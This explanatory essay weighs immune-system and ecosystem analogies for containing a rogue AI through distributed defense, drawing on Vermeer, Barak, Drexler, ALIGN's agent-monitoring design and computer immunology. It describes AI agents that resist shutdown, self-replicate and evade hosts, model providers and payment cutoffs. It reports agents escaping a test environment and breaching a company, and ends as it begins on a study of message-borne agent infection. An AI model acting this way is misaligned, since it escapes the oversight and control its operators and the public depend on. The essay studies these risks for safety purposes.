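# Immune Systems and Ecosystems as Models for Containing a Rogue AI

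## What does it mean to call many AI systems an immune system or an ecosystem?

An immune system is the cells and molecules a body uses to recognize and destroy infections. An ecosystem is a community of species and the place where they live. The species limit one another's numbers by eating one another and competing for food and space. Neither system has a central controller, yet most infections clear up and few species overrun their neighbors.

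Some computer scientists and policy writers hope that a world full of AI systems could work in a similar way. Companies and governments already run large numbers of AI agents, which are AI models given a goal, software tools and permission to act. The hope is that if one of these agents turned against the people it works for, others would notice and stop it, so nobody would have to build a single authority to watch over them all.

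### Rogue agents and distributed defense

A rogue agent is an AI system that pursues goals its operators and the public have not approved and resists attempts to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Michael Vermeer (2025), uses a wider definition that covers any system responsible for a loss of control, meaning that it operates outside human control in ways its developers or users did not intend. Resistance belongs in the narrower definition because a faulty program that anyone can switch off can be stopped without an immune system.

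Distributed defense means that many separate systems detect and stop a rogue agent with no central controller. Containment means keeping the agent or its copies from growing, whether or not anyone eliminates them. Immune systems often contain an infection without eliminating it, which is why many people carry a herpes virus for life. Similarly, Vermeer points out that shutting down the internet might stop a rogue AI from spreading, but somebody would still have to remove it from the machines it already occupied, and organize that work without the internet.

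### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case for distributed defense runs like this:

1. Many capable AI systems exist, and different people and organizations run them.
2. Most of these systems are not rogue.
3. The systems that are not rogue can detect one that is.
4. They have the means to stop it, and a motive.
5. Therefore no rogue agent can take over.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on the blog Windows on Theory, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With that arsenal it might well have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak uses computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it among attackers, defenders, and neutral, profit-seeking work. Order holds today because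 the world spends more on policing and defense than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attack. AI multiplies the strength of both sides, so he expects order to survive as long as the defenders' share of computing power stays well ahead of the attackers'.

Neutral AI systems greatly weaken the argument from numbers. An agent that processes insurance claims is not rogue, but it does not look for rogue systems either. Even if 99 percent of AI systems are harmless, hardly any of them may be looking for the other one percent. The strength of the defense depends on how much compute people assign to it, and Barak treats this as a choice that somebody has to make. He wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times, and he allows that monitoring an AI system may take more compute than running it.

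He also concedes that AI may strengthen attackers more than defenders, but argues that the advantage cannot be infinite and that very large attacks are disproportionately hard. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack, for example, is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. This is plausible for terrorists but less clear for a rogue agent that can copy itself, because it could grow through many small thefts of computing power and not need a very large attack until late.

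A defender who wants to act can also struggle to find the means. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes what happened after OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate. But American developers had limited how their models respond to requests about hacking, to prevent misuse, and those limits also blocked Hugging Face's requests. The company turned to a Chinese model instead. So even with plenty of capable AI available, a motivated defender had to search for a model that would do the work. Hugging Face also used the Chinese model to assess the attack, which is much easier than stopping one.

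Calling many AI systems an immune system or an ecosystem also tacitly assumes that they are independent of one another. A thousand agents that run on the same underlying model are, for this argument, closer to one system than to a thousand, because a trick that fools one of them will probably fool the rest, and a flaw that turns one rogue may turn many. In a correlated failure like this, many defenders fail together because they share a weakness.

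Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only that no rogue agent takes over. Barak says he is not promising safety and that a misaligned superintelligence could still cause massive harm. He claims that no absolute level of intelligence means doom by itself.

### Defenders of a body, or rivals in a habitat

People who make this argument often move between two pictures of who does the defending.

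In the immune analogy, AI defenders recognize and remove rogue agents as immune cells remove pathogens. The defenders are specialists that serve a common body. A white blood cell has no interests separate from the body's, because it cannot survive without the body. The AI counterpart is a monitoring agent that a company or government pays for solely to watch other agents.

In the ecological analogy, rival AI systems limit one another as predators and competitors do. A lynx eats hares because it is hungry, and any benefit to the forest is a side effect. Similarly, a competitor's AI agent pursues the same customers and processors as its rivals and resists anything that tries to take them.

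The ecological version seems to take less work, since nobody has to build defenders, pay for them or decide what they should protect. But it gives less assurance of safety, because when two rival AIs fight over computing power, the winner may be no better for people than the loser.

Vermeer has sketched a tool for each model. The ecosystem one, which he calls digital vermin and credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would be programs that copy themselves onto computers and use up processor time on useless calculations, leaving too little for a rogue AI spreading through the same machines. He describes this as releasing an invasive pest into an ecosystem that a new form of life is coming to dominate. The vermin would need to break into computers and rewrite themselves to survive in new ones. He considers a kill switch desirable but optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

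His other tool, hunter/killer AI, resembles an immune cell. It would spread from system to system, find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer sees a possible contradiction, since a hunter independent enough to beat a rogue AI may be too independent for people to control. The hunter would have one large advantage, because its operators could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to rely on hacked machines.

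Vermeer calls both tools highly speculative, but thinks they are more likely to work than the other options he examined, which were shutting down the global internet and detonating nuclear weapons in space to burn out electronics. Neither tool is a fully distributed defense, because one government would decide whether to launch the vermin or the hunters. Vermeer deliberately chose measures that the United States could launch by itself at short notice.

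### What people use the analogy for

A person who compares AI systems to a body or a forest may be making any of three claims, and each needs different support.

One use of an analogy is to show that something is possible, and a single working example is enough for that. Long before anyone built an airplane, birds showed that an object heavier than air could fly.

The analogy can also suggest a mechanism to copy from nature. The resemblance doesn't prove that the design will work, so the design has to be tested on its own. Many early inventors, for example, built machines that flapped their wings like birds, and the machines failed to fly.

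The most ambitious use of the analogy is to predict that a network of AI systems will usually defeat rogue agents because bodies usually defeat infections. That inference works only if the conditions that let bodies defeat infections also hold among AI systems. The five-step argument ends in a prediction, so it needs this kind of support, but writers who draw on biology mostly offer one of the weaker kinds.

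The clearest example, and one of the oldest, is K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book mainly about nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. Drexler feared that replicators, tiny machines that could copy themselves, might spread out of control. He thought no fixed wall would hold against organized malice, so he proposed devices that would "act somewhat like the white blood cells of the human immune system". He called this kind of automated defense an active shield.

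Drexler said he was arguing only that shields were possible. He admitted that nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields accurately, but he held that we can know something is possible without knowing how to do it. Cells defend themselves against viruses with molecular machines, bodies use white blood cells against bacteria, and societies use police against criminals. The defenders are still here after a billion years of this arms race. He thought defenders generally succeed because they are similar in kind to their attackers, which leaves the attacker no obvious edge, and because they fight on home ground with stockpiles, local knowledge and allies. He also reasoned that since institutions can check other institutions, "AI systems can control AI systems".

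This is a reasonable argument that successful defense is possible, but it would be a poor basis for prediction because the sample consists of survivors. Drexler acknowledged that failures had been common too, but the species and societies whose defenses failed completely are no longer around to be counted.

He did not expect shields to arise by themselves, either. A dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system to stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, so the threat would come first. He relied on what he called the leading force, the first organization to get the technology, presumably controlled by one government or a group of them. It would use its lead to build shields while rivals were still behind. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineers, it would do a million years' worth of design in one year. Attackers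 inside the protected territory would then have only what they could gather in secret.

In the following chapter, "Strategies and Survival", Drexler considered a balance of power between rivals and rejected it. With advanced AI or fast replicators, he wrote, a lag of a single day could be fatal. Two gunmen with weapons drawn are evenly balanced, but the one who shoots first wins. He wanted AI systems to check one another and proposed building redundancy and competing critics into the institutions that develop them. But he accepted the immune analogy only on the condition that one party held overwhelming power at the start, and he rejected the ecological analogy. Anyone who cites him in support of a defense with no central controller has to address both positions.

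He also wanted shields that could not double as weapons. The book's glossary, compiled by the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group, defines an active shield simply as a defensive system with built-in constraints on its offensive use. White blood cells come with no such guarantee. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy later called a shield against runaway replicators "outlandishly dangerous".

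Recent writers have mostly used the analogy to suggest a mechanism. In *To defend against malicious AI* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025), Ali Nouri argued that the United States relies too much on export controls and developers' own safeguards, and should add what he calls defensive AI, models that learn a system's normal activity, flag departures from it and act to contain them. A model that has learned a power grid's usual readings could detect an abnormal voltage before equipment fails. A model at a DNA synthesis company could check every order against a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it finds a match.

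Nouri bases his case on existing software defenses rather than biology. He points out that banks already flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds and that email providers catch phishing messages in much the same way. This is solid evidence for detecting fraud, where banks see huge numbers of past cases and the thief cannot argue with the software or rewrite it. But he writes mostly about human misuse of AI. A rogue agent would be rarer, might not resemble any recorded case, and by definition would resist. Nouri also does not think the defenses will appear unprompted, and most of his proposals are for the US government. He wants it to fund research through the national laboratories and the defense research agency DARPA, set standards with industry, help small utilities adopt the tools, and harden the defenders themselves against tampering. Some of this work is now under way in industry.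 Bomey and Sabin reported in September 2026 that Nvidia and more than 100 other companies had announced an open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and potentially quarantining them.

A more literal plan, ALIGN's *AI Immune System (AIS)*, comes from the AI Alignment Network, an organization that the University of Tokyo researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa directs. Its members want AI agents to monitor one another, because trouble can spread between agents in seconds while people may take ten minutes to notice. The design has four layers:

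- Sensors watch each agent's logs and its use of resources.
- Local guardians isolate a suspicious process or cut off its resources.
- Regional hubs decide harder cases by a vote, using a protocol meant to reach agreement within three seconds even if an attacker has compromised some of the voters.
- A global layer combines reports from everywhere and sends out new policies.

The design aims to complete the whole sequence in 15 to 30 seconds. People would keep making the decisions through 2027, and the plan calls for nearly full autonomy between 2032 and 2035. The project's first test is a contest in which participants read conversations between AI agents assessing insurance cases and look for signs of collusion, so it tests detection but not yet the ability to stop what is detected. The design also has a top layer that sends policy down to the others, which fits poorly with the idea of a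 defense that has no center.

ALIGN makes one prediction that goes beyond describing a mechanism. Its members argue that a society of AI systems could work out for itself which behavior is cooperative and which is deviant, as the immune system learns to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. They expect standards that arise this way to last longer than rules people impose from outside, because every AI system in the society has an interest in its stability. This prediction rests mostly on the analogy, and the insurance contest will not test it, since people set the standards at that stage.

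Supporters of an AI immune system have a simpler argument that does not depend on any particular design. They grant that perfect monitoring is impossible, but the body's defenses are far from perfect too. New viruses and cancers evade them, and sometimes they attack the body itself. Yet a person with no immune system could die from a small cut or from germs in the air of an ordinary room. Supporters conclude that an imperfect defense is fundamentally different from none, and that a society of AI agents needs one even if it will sometimes fail. Some add that a rogue agent would find many independent monitors harder to deceive than one.

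The comparison with a defenseless body is fair but limited, because operators without an AI immune system can still withhold permissions, isolate networks and switch machines off. Mutual monitoring should therefore be judged by what it adds to those measures and by its drawbacks. Humanity has lived with imperfect immune systems because an epidemic that kills some of its billions of people leaves others alive, whereas a single worldwide network of AI systems has no spare copy to survive a failure.

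Supporters themselves raise a harder problem, which is that a network of AI agents has no obvious equivalent of the body that an immune system belongs to and protects. The network might protect its own members, the companies that run them, or the public, whose interests can conflict. In ALIGN's plan, the standards eventually come from interaction among the AI systems, and a separate research topic aims to improve the odds that humanity finds those standards acceptable.

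## How does an immune system stop an invader with no central command?

An ordinary case of flu shows most of the mechanisms behind the immune analogy. Suppose a child breathes in an influenza virus that her body has never encountered.

### One infection, step by step

The virus first has to get past barriers. Skin and the moist linings of the nose and lungs physically block microbes, and fatty acids, acid and enzymes on those surfaces destroy many that land there. These barriers work the same way against every microbe.

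Some of the virus gets through and infects cells in the child's lungs. There it meets the innate immune system, the defenses that need no earlier experience of a germ. The review *Pattern recognition receptors* explains that innate cells have receptors that detect patterns many microbes share, such as pieces of a bacterium's outer wall. People inherit the genes for these receptors, so most have a similar set. Some innate cells, called phagocytes, swallow the microbe and destroy it. They then release chemical signals that alert other cells, according to another review, *A dual nature of γδ T cell immune memory responses*. Inflammation can begin within minutes.

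Innate cells often clear an infection on their own. When they can't, they start the adaptive immune response, which is slower and much more specific and is carried out by T cells and B cells. A dendritic cell, one of the innate cells, picks up fragments of the virus, travels to a lymph node and displays them on its surface. Immunologists call this antigen presentation, an antigen being any molecule that an immune receptor can bind. A huge number of T cells pass by in the lymph node. *The Timing of T Cell Priming and Cycling* (Obst, 2015) reports that one dendritic cell touches between 500 and 5,000 of them an hour.

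Nearly all of those T cells don't respond to the fragment, because each carries a single type of receptor that its parent cell built at random. A developing T cell or B cell joins a few gene segments picked from a larger stock, and enzymes add and remove genetic letters at the joints. For one half of an antibody (the molecule that B cells release to bind an invader), the segments alone allow about 10,000 combinations, according to *Longitudinal analysis of drift in the circulating human antibody repertoire*. The random changes at the joints multiply that number enormously. Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* that the process could in principle produce about 10⁴⁶ different T cell receptor genes. A person has fewer than 10¹² T cells, so everyone carries a tiny random sample of the possible receptors.

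The sample is still large. Sodi and colleagues estimate that an adult has more than 100 million distinct T cell receptors, each on about 1,000 cells on average. They treat this count as a minimum because a few receptors are very common and the usual methods undercount the rare ones. Antibody estimates are less precise. *Antibodies and cryptographic hash functions* gives a range of 10 million to 10 billion distinct antibodies and receptors in one person.

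With so many receptors, some will fit almost any virus. Among T cells that have not yet met an invader, between one in ten million and one in two thousand match a given fragment. A matching T cell stops moving and stays attached to the dendritic cell for about a day. It grows, makes new proteins and starts to divide. Immunologists call this clonal selection. Binding to the fragment determines which T cells multiply to attack the virus, without any organ directing the process.

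Killer T cells, which destroy infected cells, divide about 15 times on average in a strong response, enough to turn one cell into more than 30,000. Obst describes some cells that divide only 10 times and leave about a thousand descendants, and others that divide 20 times and leave a million. Helper T cells, which support the other defenders, divide about seven times. B cells also mutate their receptor genes as they multiply, and only those that bind the invader best get enough help from T cells to survive.

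Over the weeks after the child recovers, most of these cells die, but a small fraction survive as memory cells. If the same virus returns, it meets far more matching cells than it did the first time, and they react sooner. They do not multiply faster, though. In mouse experiments, *Tentative T Cells* found that memory cells respond quickly but divide slowly.

The defense needs no commander because each cell acts on what it touches and on chemical signals from nearby. But the cells follow a common plan that is largely set in advance. One genome specifies every part of the system, lymph nodes give the cells a place to meet, and regulatory T cells restrain attacks on the body's own tissue. People who want a defense without a center sometimes overlook this planning.

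### The defenders multiply more slowly than many invaders

A rough calculation shows why the adaptive response takes about a week. If 100 T cells match the virus and their number doubles every 8 hours, a 10,000-fold increase to one million takes about 13.3 doublings, or 106 hours (4.4 days).

The starting figure is about right for a mouse. *Understanding Experimental LCMV Infection of Mice*, a review of a much-studied mouse virus, reports 100 to 200 killer T cells that match one viral target. A child has many more because she has thousands of times as many T cells in total, but she also has a bigger body to defend.

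T cells can divide faster than once every eight hours. In *The Cell Cycle Time of CD8+ T Cells Responding In Vivo*, Yoon, Kim and Braciale (2010) put dyed T cells into mice and infected the mice with influenza. Each division halves the dye in a cell, so the cell's brightness shows how many times it has divided. The T cells divided about three times in six hours, or about once every two hours. They slowed after about five divisions. When the mice received a fragment of the virus instead of a live infection, the cells took about six hours per division from the start.

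Doubling accounts for only part of the delay. In the flu experiment, almost no T cells divided until the third day, because the virus first had to multiply and dendritic cells had to carry fragments of it to the lymph node. Three days of waiting and 4.4 days of doubling add up to a little over a week, which agrees with the 7 to 10 days that *The Robustness of Cellular Immunity Determines the Fate of SARS-CoV-2 Infection* gives for many first infections with a virus.

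Meanwhile the invader multiplies too. Gunawardana, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Early SARS-CoV-2 dynamics and immune responses in unvaccinated participants*, swabbed people several times a week and caught four of them early in an infection, when the virus had a median doubling time of 3.1 hours, though four people is a very small sample. Bacteria can multiply much faster or much more slowly. Forsyth, Armbruster and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Growth of Uropathogenic Escherichia coli during Human Urinary Tract Infection*, used the DNA of bacteria in patients' urine to estimate how fast they were growing. *Single passage in mouse organs enhances the survival and spread of Salmonella* tracked the number of bacteria in mouse livers and spleens, and *A lung-on-chip model of early Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection* reports a figure for tuberculosis in mice. The last column of the table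 shows how many descendants one invader would have if it kept up its pace for the 106 hours that the T cells need.

| Invader | Doubling time | Descendants of one after 106 hours |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in human urine | 22.4 minutes | about 10⁸⁵ |
| SARS-CoV-2 in the human nose | 3.1 hours | about 20 billion |
| *Salmonella* in mouse organs | 4.6 to 6.3 hours | 100,000 to 9 million |
| Tuberculosis in mice | 45 hours | about 5 |

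The figure for *E. coli* is impossible, as the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Long before that point, the bacteria run out of food and space, urine washes them out, and innate cells kill them. In mice, Forsyth and colleagues saw strains that kept dividing quickly for 30 hours while their numbers did not rise, which suggests the body was removing them about as fast as they appeared.

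In the first two weeks of a tuberculosis infection, the bacteria multiply at a rate of 0.78 per day and die at a rate of 0.41 per day, so their net growth rate is 0.37 per day. They double about every 45 hours, compared with 21 hours if none died. The innate response therefore helps even when it can't clear an infection, because it slows the invader until there are enough matching T cells and B cells. Without that delay, an adaptive response starting from 100 cells would lose to most of the microbes in the table.

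An AI defense would also face a delay, but for a different reason. Software copies itself in seconds, so a monitoring agent that could recognize a rogue agent could send a description to every other monitor almost at once, whereas a child who recovers from flu can't pass her memory T cells to a classmate. But the rogue agent would also copy itself in seconds, and someone would still have to find it and work out how to recognize it. General-purpose monitors, the counterpart of innate immune cells, would have to slow it down in the meantime.

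### Cells that live and die with the body

Immune cells rearrange the genes for their receptors but otherwise carry the same genome as the rest of the body. A T cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, so evolution has favored T cells that protect the body even when they die doing it. This sometimes fails, as in leukemias and lymphomas, where immune cells multiply in ways that harm the body, but those cells die with the patient.

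AI defenders would have no such tie to the people they protect. Copies of the same model come closest, because they share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. But a copy that escaped to another company's servers could keep running after its original owner went bankrupt, so its survival doesn't depend on the network it was meant to guard. Whether it stays loyal depends on how well its developers trained it, and people want AI defenders because they doubt that such training is reliable.

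Defenders that share a model may also fail in the same way. The body mostly avoids this problem because its immune cells share a genome but have randomized receptors, which gives them a common interest and millions of ways to recognize an invader. Developers could imitate this by giving many copies of one trusted model different detection tools, but the copies would still reason alike and share weaknesses. Using many unrelated models would add variety, but developers would have to establish separately that each one was trustworthy.

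### Weight of numbers

Sender, Weiss and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The total mass, number, and distribution of immune cells* that an average person has about 1.8 trillion immune cells, weighing about 1.2 kilograms. An infection often starts with very few microbes. Only a small fraction of immune cells have receptors that match a new virus, but innate cells don't need a match, so they heavily outnumber the invader from its first hour.

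Microbes evolve far faster than people do, and the genome that specifies a person's immune system stays fixed for life. Fruit of Preterition's *The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer*, a blog post whose author admits to knowing little immunology, argues that the body makes up for this with greater resources, because a microbe is one cell and whole organs serve the immune response. This seems broadly right, although randomly generated receptors and mutating B cells also let the body adapt within a single infection.

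AI defenders could outnumber a rogue agent in the same way if people paid for enough of them, as Barak argues in terms of shares of computing power. But the early advantage depends on how soon the defenders act. A trillion immune cells help because they are already in the tissue when the virus arrives and react to it without instructions. Processors that a government could assign to defense only after an emergency meeting would not give the same advantage, especially if the rogue agent copies itself in the meantime.

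### Who lets the defenders in?

Immune cells also get help from the body that microbes don't. Blood feeds them, bone marrow replaces them, and vessel walls let them through. Nearly every cell in the body displays pieces of the proteins it is making, so a passing T cell can check it for signs of a virus.

In 2026, commenters on a LessWrong forum post called *Personality Self-Replicators* argued about whether AI defenders would have similar privileges. The post is about agents that run on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that lets a language model act by itself for long periods. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one agent from another. An agent can copy these files to a rented server, start the program there, and pay a commercial provider to run the language model, so it doesn't need to steal the model. The post warns that such agents could spread beyond human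 control, with the most successful copies surviving and changing over time.

A self-copying agent built to hunt rogue agents would lack the privileged position that immune cells have in the body. That was the reply to a reader who thought an immune system would be easy to add because anyone can start such an agent. A hosting company would see two unfamiliar programs on its servers and have no reason to prefer either. The defensive agent would also have to put effort into protecting people, while its rivals put all of theirs into surviving and spreading, so the rivals would probably outcompete it. And a defender that copied itself could change in harmful ways.

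Another reader pointed out that a defender can't read another agent's files and has to judge by behavior. Agents don't display samples of their own contents as cells do. Only hosting companies and model providers can see most of an agent's behavior. They would see new servers, throwaway email accounts and automated sign-ups, which many legitimate programs and ordinary spammers also produce.

However, people can give defensive agents privileges that don't arise by themselves, such as funding, processors and access to logs, and cut hostile agents off from the same things. The discussion also produced a scheme for telling the two apart. A recognized security organization would give each defender a signed digital certificate that expires after a fixed time, and the defender would shut itself down when it expired. A simple password would be worse because it would eventually leak.

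The post identifies where people could cut an agent off. Hosting companies can shut down its servers, model providers can refuse to serve it, and payment companies can block its accounts. But the agent can switch to another provider or, as open models improve, to a model that nobody can withdraw. It can also hold cryptocurrency, and it may find hosting that no single company controls. Still, having to avoid every major host, provider and bank would make it much harder for the agent to operate.

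This reply answers the objection fairly well for agents that still need rented servers and commercial models. It also changes the kind of defense, because a small number of companies and governments would grant the privileges. The system would work only as well as their decisions about which agents deserve them. A rogue agent that obtained a certificate would have the same advantages as the defenders.

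### Old infections and designed ones

According to a brief history in *The Immune Paradox in Acute Anorexia Nervosa*, adaptive immunity emerged in vertebrates about 500 million years ago, and innate immunity is much older. Innate receptors fit common microbial patterns because animals without good receptors died more often. Microbes cannot easily abandon many of these patterns, so a receptor that worked against a microbe's ancestors tends to work against the microbe too.

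AI defenders have no comparable history. They could look for things that almost any rogue agent needs, such as processors, money and access to a model. These needs would be the closest equivalent to a common microbial pattern, but harmless agents share them. A rogue agent could also study the defenses and plan around them, which no virus can do.

In August 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argued by email about the active shield, Drexler's proposed defense against runaway nanomachines, which they called goo. Sandberg (1997) thought the immune system showed that shields were feasible, since it does a fairly good job against natural goo, although it uses a lot of energy. He thought the shields were unlikely to be perfect. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, agreed that biology gave some hope, but asked what would happen if somebody designed the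 parasites instead of leaving them to evolve. He suggested that people would design the defense too.

Sandberg worried about defenses that the attacker already understands. He proposed designing a defense and then letting it evolve, so that every copy would be unique and unfamiliar to the attacker. Bostrom saw no need for evolution and would instead change the design often or add random elements, partly because an attacker who knew what evolution favored could predict the results. Sandberg answered that a defense should use both, because designers are good at finding solutions far from existing ones and evolution is good at searching near them. He later added that even a planet-sized brain could not examine every possible design.

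Random receptors give the body a defense that an attacker cannot study in advance. A virus has no way to test itself against a particular child's T cells before infecting that child. Commercial security software lacks this protection, because an attacker can buy a copy and practice against it in private. A rogue agent could do the same with a widely used AI defender, trying thousands of approaches before it made a move that anyone could see.

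Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, joined the exchange and argued that an immune system of this kind works only if defense has an advantage over offense. Sandberg agreed that this was the crux, but thought defense did have the advantage. He argued that goo has to reproduce, break in and protect itself, while an artificial antibody only has to stick to the goo, so defenders could make antibodies faster than the goo could grow. Yudkowsky replied that the goo could make antibodies of its own.

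His reply shows the limits of the point that defenders can be designed too, since that only makes the two sides equal. The body has an advantage over a virus, which carries a handful of genes and is vastly simpler than the body. A rogue AI might be as capable as the systems hunting it, and could use any technique it saw them use. The defenders would then need some other advantage, such as more processors or the ability to cut off the AI's supplies.

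Yudkowsky also argued that the only reason viruses haven't wiped out humanity is that killing their hosts is bad for the viruses too. Bostrom called this a very good point. The claim is overstated, because people with no working immune system can die of germs that barely affect anyone else, so the immune system must provide much of the protection. But a microbe that quickly kills all its hosts does have nowhere left to live. A rogue agent would have a similar reason for restraint if it depended on people for servers and money, but not if it ran its own machines or somebody had built it to cause damage.

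### The species has spares

One easily missed reason immune systems succeed is that they don't have to work in everyone. If one child's defenses fail, she dies, but her classmates have different defenses and most of them live. The survivors' children inherit whatever helped. Immune systems became good through many generations of this selection, in which many people and animals died of infections.

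The method works only if individuals differ. Sandberg pointed out in his first message that many-celled animals evolved sex, despite its complications and drawbacks, to improve the immune system's chances. Sex mixes the parents' genes, so a germ that defeats one child may fail against a sibling. Random receptors add more variety. *Explore antibody repertoire in the era of AI* reports that the measured antibodies of two people overlap by only about 1 percent. The overlap is low partly because the measurements catch only a small share of anyone's antibodies, so even two samples from one person overlap little.

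A civilization is in the position of the child. If infections kill 1 percent of a population each year, births can easily replace the dead, and the population can go on indefinitely. But if a civilization's AI defenses have a 1 percent chance each year of failing so badly that nobody can recover, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

If a rogue agent ruined one company, the surviving companies could study what happened and improve their defenses, and insurers might require them to. Something like natural selection would then act on AI defenders, probably much faster than it does on animals. This could be valuable, but only if failures stay small and the survivors learn about them. It would not protect against a first failure that spreads everywhere, which is the case people most want a defense against.

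Sandberg wanted to keep something like the species' advantage. In a remark Bostrom quoted at the start of the exchange, he said he would invest in several active shields and make them slightly different from everybody else's. By the end of the month, Bostrom had concluded that a local immune system "wouldn't stand a chance" against goo designed to destroy. He thought only an infallible global one would do, and he called it "blind faith" to assume that an effective defense must exist. If he was right, Sandberg's separate shields would fall one after another, and a single worldwide shield would have to work the first time.

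## What happened when engineers built immune systems for computers and AI agents?

In 1997, while Sandberg and Bostrom were debating defenses against hypothetical nanomachines, computer scientists were already building immune systems for computers. A group at the University of New Mexico had included the feature Sandberg wanted, a defense that differs from one copy to the next.

### Random detectors for computer files

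A body makes its T cell receptors at random, so some of them fit its own proteins. Young T cells therefore pass through the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where cells that bind the body's own proteins die. Immunologists call this negative selection. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, used the same idea to detect changes in a computer file, such as those a virus makes when it inserts itself into a program. Their method works like this:

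1. Cut the clean file into short strings of equal length.
2. Generate random strings of the same length.
3. Discard every random string that matches a string in the file, and keep the rest as detectors.
4. Compare the file with the detectors at regular intervals, and treat any match as an alarm.

Suppose the file consists of the strings 0010, 1000, 1001, 0000, 0100 and 0011, and the random strings are 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. The program discards 1000 and 1001 because the file contains them, and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. If a virus later changes 0011 to 0111, the new string matches a detector and the program raises an alarm. Most virus scanners of the time searched for code from known viruses, so they missed new ones. The random detectors depend only on the clean file, so they can catch new viruses too.

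Real strings are longer, and long random strings almost never match exactly. Forrest and colleagues mostly used strings of 32 bits and counted two strings as a match if they agreed on eight bits in a row. Under that rule, two random strings match about 5 percent of the time.

If n independent detectors each match a changed string with probability p, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and 500 detectors, that is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. The formula doesn't depend on file size, so 500 detectors protect a large file as well as a small one. Forrest and colleagues tested 46 detectors with p at about 0.05, which should miss 9.4 percent of changes. In sets of 1,000 trials, the detectors missed between 8.5 and 15.7 percent.

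Generating the detectors takes the most computation, because a longer file eliminates more of the random candidates. A file of 8 strings needed about 69 candidates to yield 46 detectors, and a file of 128 strings needed about 35,000. By the same formula, a file of 256 strings, or one kilobyte, would need about 24 million. A stricter matching rule requires far fewer candidates, but each detector then catches less, so the program needs more detectors.

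The method did well against Timid, a real but simple virus for the DOS operating system that adds about 300 bytes to the end of a program. Ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials, and two caught it 73 percent of the time. Smaller changes were harder to catch. When the researchers altered a single character of a program, 100 detectors missed the change 24 percent of the time.

Each computer makes its own random detectors, so one machine may catch a virus that another misses. If every machine misses a change 24 percent of the time, the chance that five machines all miss it is 0.24^5, or about 0.08 percent. Any one machine is still fairly likely to miss it, so variety protects the population much better than it protects an individual, as it does with the immune systems of a species.

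Forrest and colleagues acknowledged several limits. The file has to be clean when the program makes the detectors. The method doesn't detect deletions, and it would miss a virus assembled from pieces of the file itself. It also suits only data that rarely changes. An AI agent writes new files and notes all day, so this kind of detector would raise alarms constantly.

### Watching what programs do

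The New Mexico group then turned from files to the behavior of running programs. A running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded the short sequences of calls that common programs make on Unix operating systems. To record normal behavior, they ran each program through as many of its ordinary uses as they could and also traced it while people used it for real work. A monitor could then raise an alarm if many of a program's sequences were not in this record. They found that short sequences distinguished normal from abnormal behavior well in several common programs.

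This is much closer to monitoring AI agents, which also requires judging by behavior. The method worked because Unix programs are repetitive. A mail server does the same few things every day, whereas people use AI agents because they can do things nobody scripted.

*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) envisioned a whole architecture that would have no trusted components, survive the loss of any part and accept imperfect detection. A decade later, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reported prototypes and commercial products, but also attacks designed to get past the monitors. One later branch of this work limits how fast a suspicious program can act, much as innate immune cells slow an invader before the body can remove it.

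In *Exploiting Execution Context for the Detection of Anomalous System Calls*, Mutz, Robertson and colleagues judged that the methods then available were either open to certain kinds of evasion or too resource-intensive to be practical. Somayaji later introduced the 1994 paper in *Learning from the Immune System*, calling the paper foundational partly because it shows how much work remains.

### IBM's digital immune system

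IBM took a different approach in the same years. In 1994, IBM researcher Jeffrey Kephart published a design in which software on each computer would look for signs of a virus and capture a sample. A separate machine would then let the virus infect decoy programs and compare the copies to extract a signature, a stretch of code that identifies the virus. Kephart also wanted infected computers to alert their neighbors, so that the cure would spread from machine to machine as the virus had.

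In the late 1990s IBM and the security company Symantec turned the idea into a product, the Digital Immune System. It could produce a remedy for an unknown virus from a sample with little human help. But the version that reached the market relied on a central laboratory, run by a company, to analyze samples from customers' computers and send back remedies.

None of these systems replaced ordinary security software. A signature scanner uses little computing power and rarely flags a harmless program. An anomaly detector has to learn what is normal on each machine, and that changes with every software update. IBM's approach mostly became part of ordinary security software. Antivirus companies now collect suspicious files from customers, analyze most of them automatically and send out updates.

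### One infected agent among a million

AI agents can be infected in a new way, by a message they read or an image they see. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles text and images. Each agent had its own name and personality, a short memory of recent chats and an album of recent images. In each round the program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album, wrote a question about it, and sent both to its partner.

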